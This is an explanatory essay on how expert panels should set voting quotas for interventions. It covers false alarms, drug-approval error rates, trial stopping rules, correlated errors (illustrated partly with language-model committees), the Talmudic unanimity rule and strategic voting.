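In a more extreme example, *Detecting Bioterror Attacks by Screening Blood Donors* calculates what would happen if the United States tested every blood donation for signs of a biological attack. A test that wrongly flagged only one healthy donation in 10,000 would still raise 1,390 false alarms a year. If there were an attack every year, about 3.7 donations a year would correctly test positive, so 99.7% of the alarms would be false.

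People seem to underestimate the problem of false alarms when they choose a warning system. In *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee asked laboratory participants how much they would pay for warnings of an event whose probability they knew. When the event was unlikely, participants did not lower their offers enough to reflect the cost of false alarms. If the people who write voting rules think the same way, they will tend to set quotas too low for rare dangers.

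### Do false alarms make people ignore later ones?

So far we have assumed that a false alarm does harm only once. If it also makes people ignore the next alarm, a low quota can undermine the protection it was meant to provide. Researchers have studied this "cry wolf" effect most closely with tornado warnings in the United States, about three quarters of which are false.

In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked people, within a month of a tornado warning, what they had done in response. Each additional percentage point in a county's false alarm ratio (the share of its warnings that were false) lowered the odds that a resident took protective action by about 2%. But residents of counties with more false alarms did not think false alarms were more frequent, and people who thought false alarms were frequent were no less likely to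 act. It is hard to see how false alarms could discourage people who haven't noticed them, and Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the result.

In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) found no evidence that false alarms made people less likely to act on warnings, based on four online surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. Neither a county's false alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether people had acted on a warning, and people who believed that false alarms were common were slightly more likely to act. But the surveys may have had little chance of detecting an effect, because the average county ratio was about 87% and some 30% of participants lived in counties where every warning had been false. People who have never had an accurate warning may not react much to a few more false ones. Participants also underestimated the ratio, putting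 it at 39% on average.

Lim and colleagues also review earlier research with contrary findings, including one that tornadoes kill and injure more people in areas with more false alarms, even after accounting for tornado strength and warning time. For floods, PreventionWeb summarizes a survey of 997 residents in which those who perceived more false alarms were less likely to evacuate, though their perceptions were again unrelated to the actual false alarm ratio.

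Places with many false alarms differ from other places in many ways, so surveys have trouble isolating the effect of the false alarms. Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2024), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, avoided this problem with an online experiment on 2,000 UK residents. Participants played ten rounds, each representing a season. In each round they had 500 points, saw a forecast, and stated how much they would pay for protection against extreme weather, which would otherwise wipe out the points. For the first nine rounds, one group received accurate forecasts, a second received too many warnings, and a third received too few. In the tenth round, everyone received accurate forecasts.

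When that last forecast was a warning, people who had received accurate forecasts offered 330 points on average, and those who had received too many warnings offered 305. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues call this a small effect. People who had experienced many missed alarms became more careful. They offered 349 points after a warning and 202 without one, compared with 330 and 170 in the accurate group.

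Even this small effect could matter for the panel of nine. In the experiment, about 25% of warnings were false in the accurate group and 58% in the group with too many warnings. Lowering the panel's quota from five to four raises its share of false alarms by a similar amount, from 28% to 62%. The computer set the price of protection at random between 0 and 500 points, so an average offer of 330 buys protection 66% of the time and one of 305 buys it 61% of the time. If people act on the panel's alarms at those rates, a quota of five protects them in 65% of dangerous cases and a quota of four in 61%. The lower quota then causes more false alarms and protects people less often, so no cost ratio can justify it.

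With a quota of five, the panel already catches 98% of dangers, so even a slight loss of trust outweighs the little that is left to gain. The estimate is rough, since people who spend ten minutes on a game may react differently from people who hear from an expert body once every few years. The loss of trust also matters only if the intervention depends on public cooperation. A decision to stop a drug trial, for example, takes effect whether or not the public has grown tired of such decisions.

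A single false alarm may do little damage. In October 2024, Israel's earthquake warning system mistook a planned military explosion for a magnitude 5.2 earthquake and alerted more than a million people. A survey of 1,043 people soon afterwards found that most were still willing to follow such alerts, although they tolerated false earthquake alerts less than false missile alerts (Yagoda-Biran, Nof and Zwebner, 2026, *Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning alert*).

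Real alarms can also wear people out. Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023), in *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, studied more than 3,000 alerts sent through a smartphone app. An earlier version of the work, *Civil Response to Government Alerts Declines During Russian Invasion of Ukraine*, reports that people quickly sought shelter at first but responded less as the war went on, and that the accuracy of the alerts did not explain the decline. It estimates that a sustained response could have prevented 8–15% of the casualties in later periods. A body that worries about fatigue may therefore need to limit the total number of alarms it raises, not just the false ones.

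### Error rates for drug approval

In drug regulation, either error can be the more harmful one. If we count rejecting a drug as the intervention, approving a useless drug is a missed alarm and rejecting an effective one is a false alarm. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, used data on the burden of disease to work out what rate of each error a regulator should accept. The 2015 working paper by Montazerhodjat and Lo gives the details.

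They measure the severity of a disease as

severity = (D + Y)/(D + N),

where D is the number of deaths in a year, Y is the number of years that patients live with disability, weighted by how bad the disability is, and N is the number of people with the disease. The same formula gives 0.07 for the adverse effects of medical treatment, which serves as the cost per patient of approving a useless drug. Rejecting an effective drug costs each patient the severity of the disease. The model also includes the cost of learning more. Each additional patient in each arm of the trial delays an effective drug for everyone, at a cost of 0.004% of the total harm of rejecting it. The model then chooses the trial size and the approval threshold that minimize total expected harm.

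| Disease | Severity | Patients per arm | Useless drugs approved | Effective drugs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% | 1.2% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% | 1.3% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 1,633 | 8.1% | 1.5% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% | 1.8% |

The usual standard allows 2.5% of useless drugs to be approved, whatever the disease. According to the model, this is far too strict for pancreatic cancer, where rejecting an effective drug is about ten times as bad as approving a useless one, and too lenient for prostate cancer. In the 2019 version, the optimal rate is 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer. Montazerhodjat and Lo also calculated that a trial that approves 2.5% of useless drugs and rejects 10% of effective ones would be ideal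 for a disease with a severity of only 0.02 and about 17,500 patients.

The results depend on the strong assumptions that every drug has the same side effects and that half of all drugs that reach the trial work. The second assumption matters a great deal because the base rate enters the calculation in the same way as severity. If only one drug in ten worked, the best rate of approving useless drugs for pancreatic cancer would be roughly 5% instead of 28%.

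A more general objection is that nobody can put numbers on these harms. *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs* (2021) quotes a 1994 warning that the consequences of stopping a trial are too uncertain for such numbers to be more than "rather speculative". This is a bigger problem for a regulator choosing between 5% and 28% than for the panel of nine, whose best quota stays the same even when the ratio of the harms varies sixteenfold.

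### Stopping a trial for harm

Boards that monitor clinical trials can be cautious by adjusting how strong the evidence must be, without changing how many members have to agree. They look at the results while the trial is still running and judge them by a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the treatment had no effect. Each look is another chance to mistake random variation for an effect, so a board that looks five times and stops whenever the p-value is below 0.05 will stop about 14% of trials of treatments that make no difference.

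Stopping boundaries limit false alarms from repeated looks at the data by requiring stronger evidence at the early looks. The Haybittle–Peto boundary uses the same strict threshold, often 0.001, at every look before the last. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary starts very strict and relaxes as data accumulate. With a single look halfway through, its p-value threshold is about 0.003 to 0.005 at that look, depending on the version, and almost the usual 0.05 at the end. The Lan–DeMets method spreads the permitted 5% chance of a false alarm over the trial, so the board need not fix the number of looks in advance. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for writing trial protocols, asks researchers to explain their stopping rules and say who makes the final decision.

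A board can require less evidence of harm than of benefit if it considers missing a dangerous treatment worse than stopping a safe one. In ART, a ventilation trial for patients with acute lung failure, one group received a treatment meant to reopen collapsed parts of the lung. *Statistical analysis plan for the Alveolar Recruitment for Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome* describes a monitoring board of an epidemiologist, an intensive care doctor and a statistician that reviewed the results after 172 deaths and again after 344. The board needed evidence "beyond a reasonable doubt" that the treatment was harmful, which the plan defined as higher 28-day mortality with a p-value below 0.01.

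With equal groups and a two-sided test, we estimate that patients who received the treatment would have had to die at about 1.5 times the rate of the others for the result to cross the bar of 0.01 at the first look, and 1.3 times at the second. A bar of 0.001 would have required about 1.65 and 1.4 times. If the treatment really did raise the death rate by half, the first look would reveal it about 53% of the time with a bar of 0.01, but only 26% of the time with a bar of 0.001. However, a harmless treatment would cross the bar for harm by chance in 0.5% of trials with the 0.01 bar, compared with 0.05% with the stricter one. A less strict bar, like a lower quota, misses fewer real harms but raises more false alarms.

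Other trials have used much stricter thresholds for harm. *Effect of intermediate care on mortality following emergency abdominal surgery* set a threshold of 0.001 for both benefit and harm, and the results had to cross it at two successive looks before the board could advise stopping. *DOuble SEquential External Defibrillation for Refractory Ventricular Fibrillation (DOSE VF)*, a trial of treatments for cardiac arrest, required a one-sided p-value below 0.0005 to stop for harm. *Detailed statistical analysis plan for the SafeBoosC III trial*, which covers a trial of brain oxygen monitoring, based the board's advice mainly on safety and suggested Lan–DeMets boundaries designed to detect a rise in mortality from 25% to 50%. One reason to be strict is that early results are noisy, and a trial that stops too soon may never settle whether the treatment works.

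### Counting caution twice

A body that worries more about missed alarms than false ones can lower the number of votes needed to trigger an intervention, or it can ask members to weigh the harm from each kind of error when they vote. If it does both, it adjusts for the same concern twice.

In the earlier panel example, each member sees a test score. The base rate of danger is still 5%, and a missed alarm is 100 times as bad as a false one. If the panel asks "Does your evidence point towards danger?", members vote yes in 80% of dangerous cases and 20% of harmless ones. If it asks "Would you fire?", and each member weighs the base rate and the harm from each kind of error as though deciding alone, they vote yes in 97% of dangerous cases and 56% of harmless ones. The table shows the results for 10,000 cases, with total harm expressed as an equivalent number of false alarms.

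| Question | Quota | False alarms | Missed dangers | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does your evidence point towards danger? | 5 | 186 | 9.8 | 1,165 |
| Does your evidence point towards danger? | 4 | 814 | 1.5 | 967 |
| Would you fire? | 4 | 8,035 | Almost none | 8,035 |
| Would you fire? | 5 | 6,074 | Almost none | 6,074 |
| Would you fire? | 7 | 1,525 | 1.4 | 1,664 |

A quota of four is best when members report only their evidence. The same quota does eight times as much harm when combined with the second question. The panel then sounds the alarm in 85% of harmless cases, and an alarm raises the probability of danger only from 5% to 5.9%.

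If members have already weighed the costs, the best quota is seven, a three-quarters supermajority. An outsider who saw only the quotas would think the panel needing seven votes cared less about missed alarms than the panel needing four, but both use the same cost ratio. As in the earlier example, the panel that asks its members only about the evidence does better.

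## What happens when experts make the same mistakes

The error rates so far assume that the nine members make their mistakes on different cases. But the members may have trained in the same few departments, read the same outbreak report or relied on the same laboratory. If one of those sources is wrong, several members will make the same mistake. Some cases also mislead almost everyone who looks at them.

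Shared errors are easiest to study in language models, because researchers can put thousands of identical questions to hundreds of them. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 349 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 71 on another. In the second set, where each question had three wrong answers, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company, with the same underlying architecture or of similar size tended to share more errors. The most accurate models shared the most, even when different companies had built them.

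That 60% is only weak evidence for a trigger body, because two members who are both wrong in a yes-or-no vote always agree. What matters is how often they are wrong on the same cases. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) comes closer to measuring this. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of its fifteen models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Weak models on the panel may explain some of that gap.

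### The one-factor model

A simple model splits whatever leads a member astray into a part that all members share and a part of the member's own. It comes from credit risk, where it describes loans that default together. In each case, member i has an error score

Zᵢ = √ρ · W + √(1 − ρ) · εᵢ

and votes wrongly if the score is above Φ⁻¹(p). W is the shared part, such as a misleading report, and εᵢ is the member's own part. Both are random draws from a standard normal distribution. Φ is that distribution's cumulative probability, so the cutoff Φ⁻¹(p) makes each member right with probability p. The correlation ρ runs from 0, where members err independently, to 1, where they all vote alike.

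If ρ is 0.6 and members are right 80% of the time, then when one member gets a case wrong, each colleague has a 50% chance of also being wrong, instead of 20%. The error rate of a very large panel under simple majority can be calculated in three steps.

1. For a given value of W, members err independently, all with the same probability. In a very large panel, the share of members who are wrong equals that probability.
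2. The majority is wrong when the probability is above one half, which happens when √ρ · W is above Φ⁻¹(p).
3. Since W has a standard normal distribution, the chance of this is

error = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ).

For p = 0.8, Φ⁻¹(p) is 0.842, and for ρ = 0.6, √ρ is 0.775. The error rate of an infinitely large panel is therefore Φ(−1.087), or about 14%. A panel of nine has an error rate of 2% if its members are independent, but 15% with this correlation, so adding more members would barely reduce its errors.

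*Odds Law* (2026) expresses the same loss as an effective committee size of n/(1 + (n − 1)γ), where n is the number of members and γ is the correlation between the votes themselves. In the example, γ is about 0.37, so the vote share of the nine members varies as much as that of 2.3 independent members. The effective size never exceeds 2.7, however many members join.

Correlated errors don't always keep a majority vote's error rate from approaching zero as the panel grows. *Odds Law* proves that in a very large panel, the majority is wrong exactly as often as the shared cause pushes members' accuracy below one half. Suppose members are right 95% of the time in half of all cases and 65% of the time in the other half. Their errors are correlated because they find the same cases harder, but a large enough panel would still almost always be right. If they are instead right 95% of the time in three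 quarters of cases and 35% of the time in the rest, their average accuracy is the same 80%, but a very large panel is wrong in 25% of cases, more often than a single member. A body therefore needs to know whether its members' accuracy falls below one half on difficult cases.

Theorists of human juries have studied correlated votes since at least the 1980s. Boland, Proschan and Tong (1989) analysed majorities in which members follow a leader, and Ladha (1992) derived bounds on how reliable a majority can be when votes are correlated. Berend and Sapir (2007) asked when a larger panel does better, and Kaniovski and Zaigraev (2011) looked for the best jury design.

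### What the extreme quotas lose

When members judge independently, a panel with a quota of one almost never misses a danger and a panel with a quota of nine almost never raises a false alarm, because all nine members would have to make the same mistake at once. The next table compares the panel's error rates at ρ = 0 and ρ = 0.6, assuming the correlation is the same in dangerous and harmless cases.

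| Votes to fire (of nine) | False alarms, independent | False alarms, ρ = 0.6 | Missed alarms, independent | Missed alarms, ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 54% | 0.00005% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 56% | 38% | 0.002% | 4.2% |
| 4 | 8.6% | 21% | 0.3% | 11% |
| 5 | 2.0% | 15% | 2.0% | 15% |
| 9 | 0.00005% | 1.9% | 87% | 54% |

Under a quota of one, the panel misses about 36,000 times as many dangers as it would if its members erred independently. It also raises fewer false alarms, because members' errors tend to fall on the same harmless case instead of each setting off a false alarm in a different one. As ρ approaches 1, every quota gives the 20% error rate of a single member.

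Shared errors also change which quota is best. At a base rate of 5%, with a missed alarm 100 times as bad as a false one, the best quota falls from four for independent members to two at ρ = 0.6. At that correlation, the total harm in 10,000 cases equals that of 5,722 false alarms with a quota of two, compared with 7,319 with a quota of four. If missed and false alarms are equally bad, the best quota rises from six to nine, and even then the panel does only slightly better than one that never raises an alarm. Each vote is weaker evidence when members share errors, so the base rate and the relative harm of missed and false alarms matter more and move the best quota further from the middle.

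After a unanimous vote to intervene, the probability of danger is only 56%, compared with 99.99% if the members were independent. A unanimous vote against is also less reassuring. With independent members, the panel should intervene despite nine votes against only if a missed alarm is at least about five million times as bad as a false one. At ρ = 0.6, it should do so if a missed alarm is at least 467 times as bad.

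Engineers call the equivalent problem common-cause failure. The earlier table of reactor sensors assumed that each sensor had a 1% chance of missing a dangerous condition and that the sensors shared no faults. If a tenth of those failures had a cause that disabled every sensor at once, such as a bad calibration, a two-out-of-three system would fail 0.12% of the time instead of 0.03%, and a two-out-of-four system would fail 0.10% of the time instead of 0.0004%. Adding the fourth sensor would then prevent only about a fifth of the failures, instead of making them 75 times rarer.

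Repeating a test has the same weakness. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) examines the Rabin–Miller test, which cryptographic software uses to check that a number is prime. Each run wrongly accepts a non-prime at most a quarter of the time, so the probability that 64 runs all accept one should be at most 2⁻¹²⁸. But all the runs use the same copy of the program, and a memory error could change one bit so that the program accepts every number. Gunn and colleagues estimate that over a month this makes a wrong acceptance more than 2⁸⁰ times as likely as the calculation suggests. Error-correcting memory reduces this risk, whereas adding more runs does not.

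### Correlations measured in 28 language models

A correlation of 0.6 is realistic for language models. Haifeng Li and Mo Hai also used the 174,384 votes in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* to measure how often the 28 models erred together on the four tasks (checking claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers). Twenty of the models were open-weight (anyone can download them) and eight were commercial.

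The models voted to approve or reject proposals. Rejecting a proposal corresponds to triggering an intervention, so approving a bad proposal is a missed alarm and rejecting a good one is a false alarm. If approval requires k of n votes, then n − k + 1 rejections trigger the intervention, so any one member can trigger it when approval must be unanimous.

For open-weight models from different families, the average correlation was about 0.58 on good (harmless) proposals and 0.60 on bad (dangerous) ones. Most pairs fell between 0.24 and 0.85. By the formula above, if members are right 80% of the time, an infinitely large panel with correlations in that range would still make 21% to 90% as many errors as a single member. When Li and Hai asked the same model repeatedly, the median correlation was 1.00 and taking the majority of three answers barely helped, so a panel of nine copies of one model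 would do about as well as a single copy.

Besides simple majority and the cost-based quota compared earlier, they tried a quota based on both costs and the measured correlations. The loss is again a cost-weighted sum of the two error rates.

| How the quota was chosen | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Simple majority | 60.25 |
| Costs considered, errors treated as independent | 52.50 |
| Costs and measured correlations considered | 50.77 |

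Considering correlations changed the chosen quota in 40.90% of cases but reduced the loss by only 1.73 units (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 2.33). About 82% of the total improvement came from considering costs, so a body that can consider only one of the two should choose costs. Ignoring correlations distorts a body's estimate of its losses more than it increases them. Predictions that assumed independence missed the actual losses by about twice as much as predictions that used the measured correlations.

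The benchmarks differ from the work of a safety body. Li and Hai tested the quotas on new items, but these came from the same four benchmarks they had used to estimate the correlations. Every item had a known answer, and roughly half were bad, a far higher share than a panel that watches for rare dangers would see. At a base rate of 5%, the weights they used correspond to treating a missed danger as about 5 to 76 times worse than a false alarm, so the results provide little evidence about bodies for which it is hundreds of times worse. They also could not measure some correlations, because the votes of a model that approves nearly everything don't show which cases it rates as suspicious.

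### When a unanimous vote is weaker evidence

In the one-factor model, if the correlation is the same in dangerous and harmless cases, more votes to intervene always mean that danger is more likely. This may not hold if a rare flaw overrides everyone's judgement.

Gunn and colleagues illustrate this with police line-ups. They assume that half of all suspects are guilty, and that in a fair line-up a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They also assume that one line-up in a hundred is biased, perhaps because only the suspect fits the description, and that witnesses then choose the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. The probability of guilt peaks at about 94% after three unanimous identifications, then falls as more witnesses agree. Further agreement makes it more likely that the line-up was biased, because witnesses at a fair line-up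 make too many mistakes to agree so often.

The same can happen to the panel of nine. Suppose the members are independent, except that in 1% of cases a contaminated laboratory sample indicates danger whether or not there is any. The table gives the probability of real danger at a base rate of 5%.

| Votes to fire | No shared flaw | Flaw makes every member vote to fire | Flaw makes each member 95% likely to vote to fire |
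|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| 6 | 77% | 77% | 77% |
| 7 | 98% | 98% | 94% |
| 8 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 84% |
| 9 | 99.99% | 43% | 54% |

If the flaw always produces a unanimous vote, nine votes are weaker evidence than six. Even a rare flaw matters, because a vote of nine to none is weaker evidence than eight to one once the flaw affects more than about one case in 130,000.

A 43% probability of danger is rarely a reason not to fire, because the panel should fire whenever a missed alarm is more than about 1.3 times as bad as a false one. For a safety body, a flaw that hides danger is more worrying. If a faulty instrument makes all nine members vote against firing in 1% of cases, the chance of danger after a unanimous "no" is 0.37%, about a thousand times the chance after a vote of eight to one against. If a missed alarm is 300 times as bad as a false one, the panel should then fire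 when nobody votes for it, but not when one, two or three members do. A body would be wiser to check the instrument first, if it has time.

Li and Hai found that the one-factor model can produce the same reversal without a separate flaw if members' errors are more strongly correlated on bad proposals than on good ones. In a nine-member example, unanimous approval was weaker evidence that a proposal was good than eight approvals out of nine. For a trigger body, a unanimous vote not to fire can therefore be less reassuring than the same vote with one dissenter.

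### A court that acquitted when every judge convicted

The Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court, had a rule that seems to reflect this suspicion. In Sefaria's translation of the Talmud, Rav Kahana says that if all the judges in a capital case see fit to convict, the defendant goes free. The Talmud's own reason is that the court had to wait overnight before convicting, in case a judge thought of an argument for acquittal, and nobody would be looking for one if every judge already favoured conviction.

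*The Unanimous Verdict According to the Talmud* (Glatt, 2013) describes how later commentators disagreed about the rule. In the nineteenth century, Zvi Hirsch Chajes thought unanimity was a sign of collusion. Others argued from the purpose of punishment, for example that a defendant whom every judge condemned would repent without being punished. The medieval scholar Meir Halevi Abulafia read the key word as "sent away" and concluded that the court executed such a defendant at once instead of acquitting him.

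Two recent models support the rule because a shared flaw may lie behind the votes. Gunn and colleagues apply their line-up reasoning to a court of 23 judges and find that the probability of guilt falls as the judges approach unanimity. They concede that the exact curve is unlikely to be right, partly because the judges talked to each other. Dewan, in *When Consensus Acquits*, supposes that a ruler may have captured the court and forced every judge to convict. A single dissent then shows that the judges were free, which makes the other votes believable. The rule also deters capture, because the ruler gains nothing from a unanimous verdict. But the rule works only if the ruler would rather give up the conviction than arrange a fake dissent. A trigger body that distrusted unanimity would have the same weakness, since anyone who controlled all nine votes could tell one member to vote the other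 way.

In *Optimal Decision Mechanisms for Committees*, Kattwinkel and Winter (2026) derive a similar rule from jurors' motives, without assuming a shared flaw. Their jurors have independent evidence but are more willing to convict than the lawmaker would like. In their example of nine jurors, the jurors want to convict on three signs of guilt, while the lawmaker requires five. If conviction took five votes, a juror whose own evidence pointed to innocence would affect the verdict only if exactly four others voted guilty, and would then want a conviction anyway. That juror would therefore vote guilty against the evidence. Acquitting when there are too many guilty votes makes this risky, because the dishonest vote could cause an acquittal.

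The two explanations differ on how strongly a unanimous vote indicates guilt. If there is a shared flaw, the vote is weak evidence, and acquitting can be the right decision. In Kattwinkel and Winter's model, it is the strongest evidence of guilt the court can have, but the court still acquits a probably guilty person to keep the other votes honest.

Neither explanation applies easily to the panel of nine. If 23 honest judges each recognize guilt 75% of the time, as Gunn and colleagues assume, all 23 vote guilty in only 0.13% of guilty cases, so acquitting on a unanimous guilty vote frees few guilty people. The panel of nine votes unanimously to intervene in 13% of dangerous cases if its members are independent. If it refused to intervene when unanimous, it would miss more than one danger in eight.

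### A different member or another similar one

When members share errors, a panel's composition can matter more than its size. Suppose each of the nine members is right 80% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.6. The panel then replaces one of them with someone equally accurate whose errors are independent of the others'. The table shows the effect on each kind of error under simple majority.

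| Panel | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Nine similar members | 15.1% |
| Unlimited similar members | 13.9% |
| Eight similar members and one independent | 13.8% |
| Three unrelated groups of three similar members | 6.3% |
| Nine independent members | 2.0% |

Replacing one member with an independent expert helps this panel as much as adding any number of similar members. The independent expert can be less accurate than the member they replace. Under simple majority, the replacement improves the panel if the independent expert is right more than about 56% of the time. Below that, the similar expert is the better choice.

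An independent member's opinion matters most when the other members all agree. If the base rate of danger is 5% and nine similar members vote to trigger the intervention, the probability of danger is 56%. A tenth similar member who agrees raises it to 58%. An equally accurate independent member would raise it to 84% by agreeing or lower it to 24% by disagreeing. But under simple majority, one dissent against nine votes can't change the outcome, so the panel has to consider who dissented as well as count the votes.

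It is hard to tell from the outside which experts will make different mistakes, and using models from different companies does not guarantee that they will. Kim and colleagues found two models from different companies that gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and knew of no public link between them. Li and Hai found no clear difference in correlation between pairs of models from the same family and pairs from different families, after adjusting for ability and task. Asking the open-weight models to reason step by step lowered the estimated correlations in all four tasks, though not always by a clear margin, and it made no clear difference for the commercial models.

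A direct way to check whether candidates make the same mistakes is to give them past cases with known outcomes and compare their errors, separately for dangerous and harmless cases. A body that deals with rare dangers will have few dangerous cases to use, but it can still ask what each member bases their judgement on. If eight members rely on the same surveillance data, a ninth who has visited the affected hospitals may be more useful than another expert on the data, even one with a better record.

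The quota affects how much such a member helps. If one vote is enough to trigger the intervention, replacing one of the nine similar members with an equally accurate independent one cuts missed dangers from 1.9% to 0.4%, a much larger improvement than under simple majority. It also raises false alarms from 54% to 62%, because the new member's mistakes are a separate source of false alarms.

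## Why members may vote against their own evidence

The error rates for the panel of nine assume that its members vote sincerely. But an expert who wants the panel to decide correctly may have good reason to vote against their own evidence once they consider when a single vote can affect the decision. Game theorists call this strategic voting. It can arise even among members who share the same goal and differ only in the evidence they have seen.

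### When one vote decides

A member's vote affects the outcome only if the other votes leave it undecided. The member is then "pivotal". A member who cares only about the outcome should therefore vote as if pivotal. Being pivotal is also evidence, because it means that the others voted in a particular way.

Suppose danger is as likely as not, the two errors are equally bad, and the other eight members vote sincerely. If firing takes five votes, a member's vote decides the outcome only when the others split four to four. Those votes cancel out, so the member should follow their own evidence. If firing takes all nine votes, a member's vote matters only when all eight others vote to fire, which makes the odds of danger 65,536 to one. If the member's own evidence points to safety, the odds fall to 16,384 to one. A sincere vote would then block an intervention that is almost certainly needed.

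*Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Austen-Smith and Banks, 1996) showed that sincere voting may not be a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody can do better by changing only their own strategy. According to Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich's summary, when members are equally competent, sincere voting is rational if and only if the voting rule is the one that works best when everyone votes sincerely.

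A quota of k is best when the panel should trigger the intervention if k members have evidence of danger, but not if only k − 1 do. A member's vote changes the outcome only when exactly k − 1 others vote to trigger it. If the others voted on their evidence, the member's own evidence either brings the total to k, which justifies the intervention, or leaves it at k − 1, which does not. With the best quota, a member who assumes their vote is decisive should therefore still follow their own evidence.

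With a base rate of 5% and a missed alarm 100 times as bad as a false one, the best quota is four, and members can safely vote sincerely. If the panel used a simple majority, a pivotal member with reassuring evidence would know that four of the nine members had evidence of danger. Danger would then be 1.3% likely, which is just enough to justify firing. In equilibrium, members with reassuring evidence would vote to fire about 2% of the time. This strategic voting would reduce the total harm in 10,000 cases only from 1,165 units to about 1,156, while the right quota would reduce it to 967.

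When members differ in ability, voting according to their own evidence may not be rational, even under the best quota. In an example from Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich, one member of a two-person committee is always right and the other is almost always right. If danger is slightly less likely than safety, the best quota is two votes to trigger the intervention. The second member should then vote to trigger it whatever their evidence, because this leaves the decision to the member who is always right.

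### Unanimity to fire with strategic members

Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, applied this reasoning to juries that must agree unanimously to convict. In their model, unanimity can produce high rates of both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, although people often suppose that it protects the innocent while acquitting more of the guilty.

The result for a trigger body can be derived in five steps. We again assume that danger is as likely as not, and that missing a danger is as bad as intervening unnecessarily. Each member's evidence is right with probability p.

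1. Members with evidence of danger always vote to fire. Let s be the probability that a member with reassuring evidence also votes to fire. Each member then votes to fire with probability h = p + (1 − p)s in dangerous cases and f = (1 − p) + ps in harmless ones.
2. A member is pivotal only if the other n − 1 members all vote to fire. This multiplies the odds of danger by (h/f)ⁿ⁻¹, and the member's own reassuring evidence divides them by p/(1 − p).
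3. Members will sometimes vote one way and sometimes the other on the same evidence only if both votes are equally good. The two factors must therefore cancel out, so (h/f)ⁿ⁻¹ = p/(1 − p).
4. For the panel of nine, h/f is the eighth root of 4, or 1.19. Solving for s gives 0.75.
5. Each member then votes to fire in 95% of dangerous cases and 80% of harmless ones. All nine do so in 63% of dangerous cases and 13% of harmless ones.

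A member whose evidence points to "safe" therefore votes to fire three times out of four. They don't do so every time because if everyone always voted to fire, a member would learn nothing about the others' evidence from being pivotal, and would again do best to follow their own evidence.

| Rule and behaviour | False alarms | Missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity to fire, sincere | 0.00005% | 87% |
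| Unanimity to fire, strategic | 13% | 37% |
| Simple majority, sincere or strategic | 2% | 2% |

Strategic voting cuts the unanimous panel's average error rate from 43% to 25%, so members who vote against their evidence are improving the results of a bad rule. *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation* (McLennan 1998) gives a general reason. When members share a goal, the combination of strategies that serves it best must be an equilibrium, because if one member could improve the outcome by changing strategy alone, that combination would not be the best. The best equilibrium is therefore never worse than sincere voting.

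But 25% is still worse than the 20% error rate of one member deciding alone. The panel could match that rate if eight members agreed to always vote to fire and left the decision to the ninth. This is also an equilibrium, but it makes no use of the eight members' evidence.

Nor do more members help, as the next table shows for members who are right 80% of the time.

| Members | "Safe" members who vote to fire | False alarms, unanimity | Missed alarms, unanimity | Either error, simple majority |
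|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29% | 8% | 37% | 10% |
| 9 | 75% | 13% | 37% | 2% |
| 25 | 91% | 15% | 37% | 0.04% |
| Unlimited | Nearly all | 16% | 37% | 0% |

False alarms become more common as the panel grows, even though more people have to agree. This happens because each member relies more on the others having good reasons for their votes.

If one vote is enough to trigger the intervention, the results are reversed. Members with evidence of danger vote against intervening 75% of the time, because their vote changes the outcome only when nobody else has seen a reason to intervene. The panel misses 13% of dangers and raises false alarms in 37% of harmless cases. A veto over continuing therefore gives less protection than it seems to if its holders assume that someone else would have spoken up.

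These figures depend on the even odds. If the base rate of danger is 5% and a missed danger is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, a member with reassuring evidence already thinks danger likely enough to justify firing, and being pivotal can only strengthen that view. Under unanimity to fire, every member then votes to fire in every case, so the panel's decisions no longer depend on its expertise.

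### Evidence of unlimited strength

Each member of the panel of nine has evidence that changes the odds by the same factor of four. Unanimity works better if one member can sometimes hold evidence strong enough to outweigh all the others'.

*Information Comparison of Order Statistics, with Applications to Auctions and Voting* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2026) shows how the voting rule affects whether a large panel reaches the right decision. Suppose each member sees a score and votes to trigger the intervention if it is above a common cutoff. If triggering takes k votes, the panel intervenes exactly when the k-th highest score is above the cutoff. Under a proportional rule such as simple majority, that score comes from the middle of a large group, where chance variation averages out. Under unanimity, the outcome depends on the lowest score, so a large group reaches the right decision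 only if very low scores can be arbitrarily strong evidence of safety.

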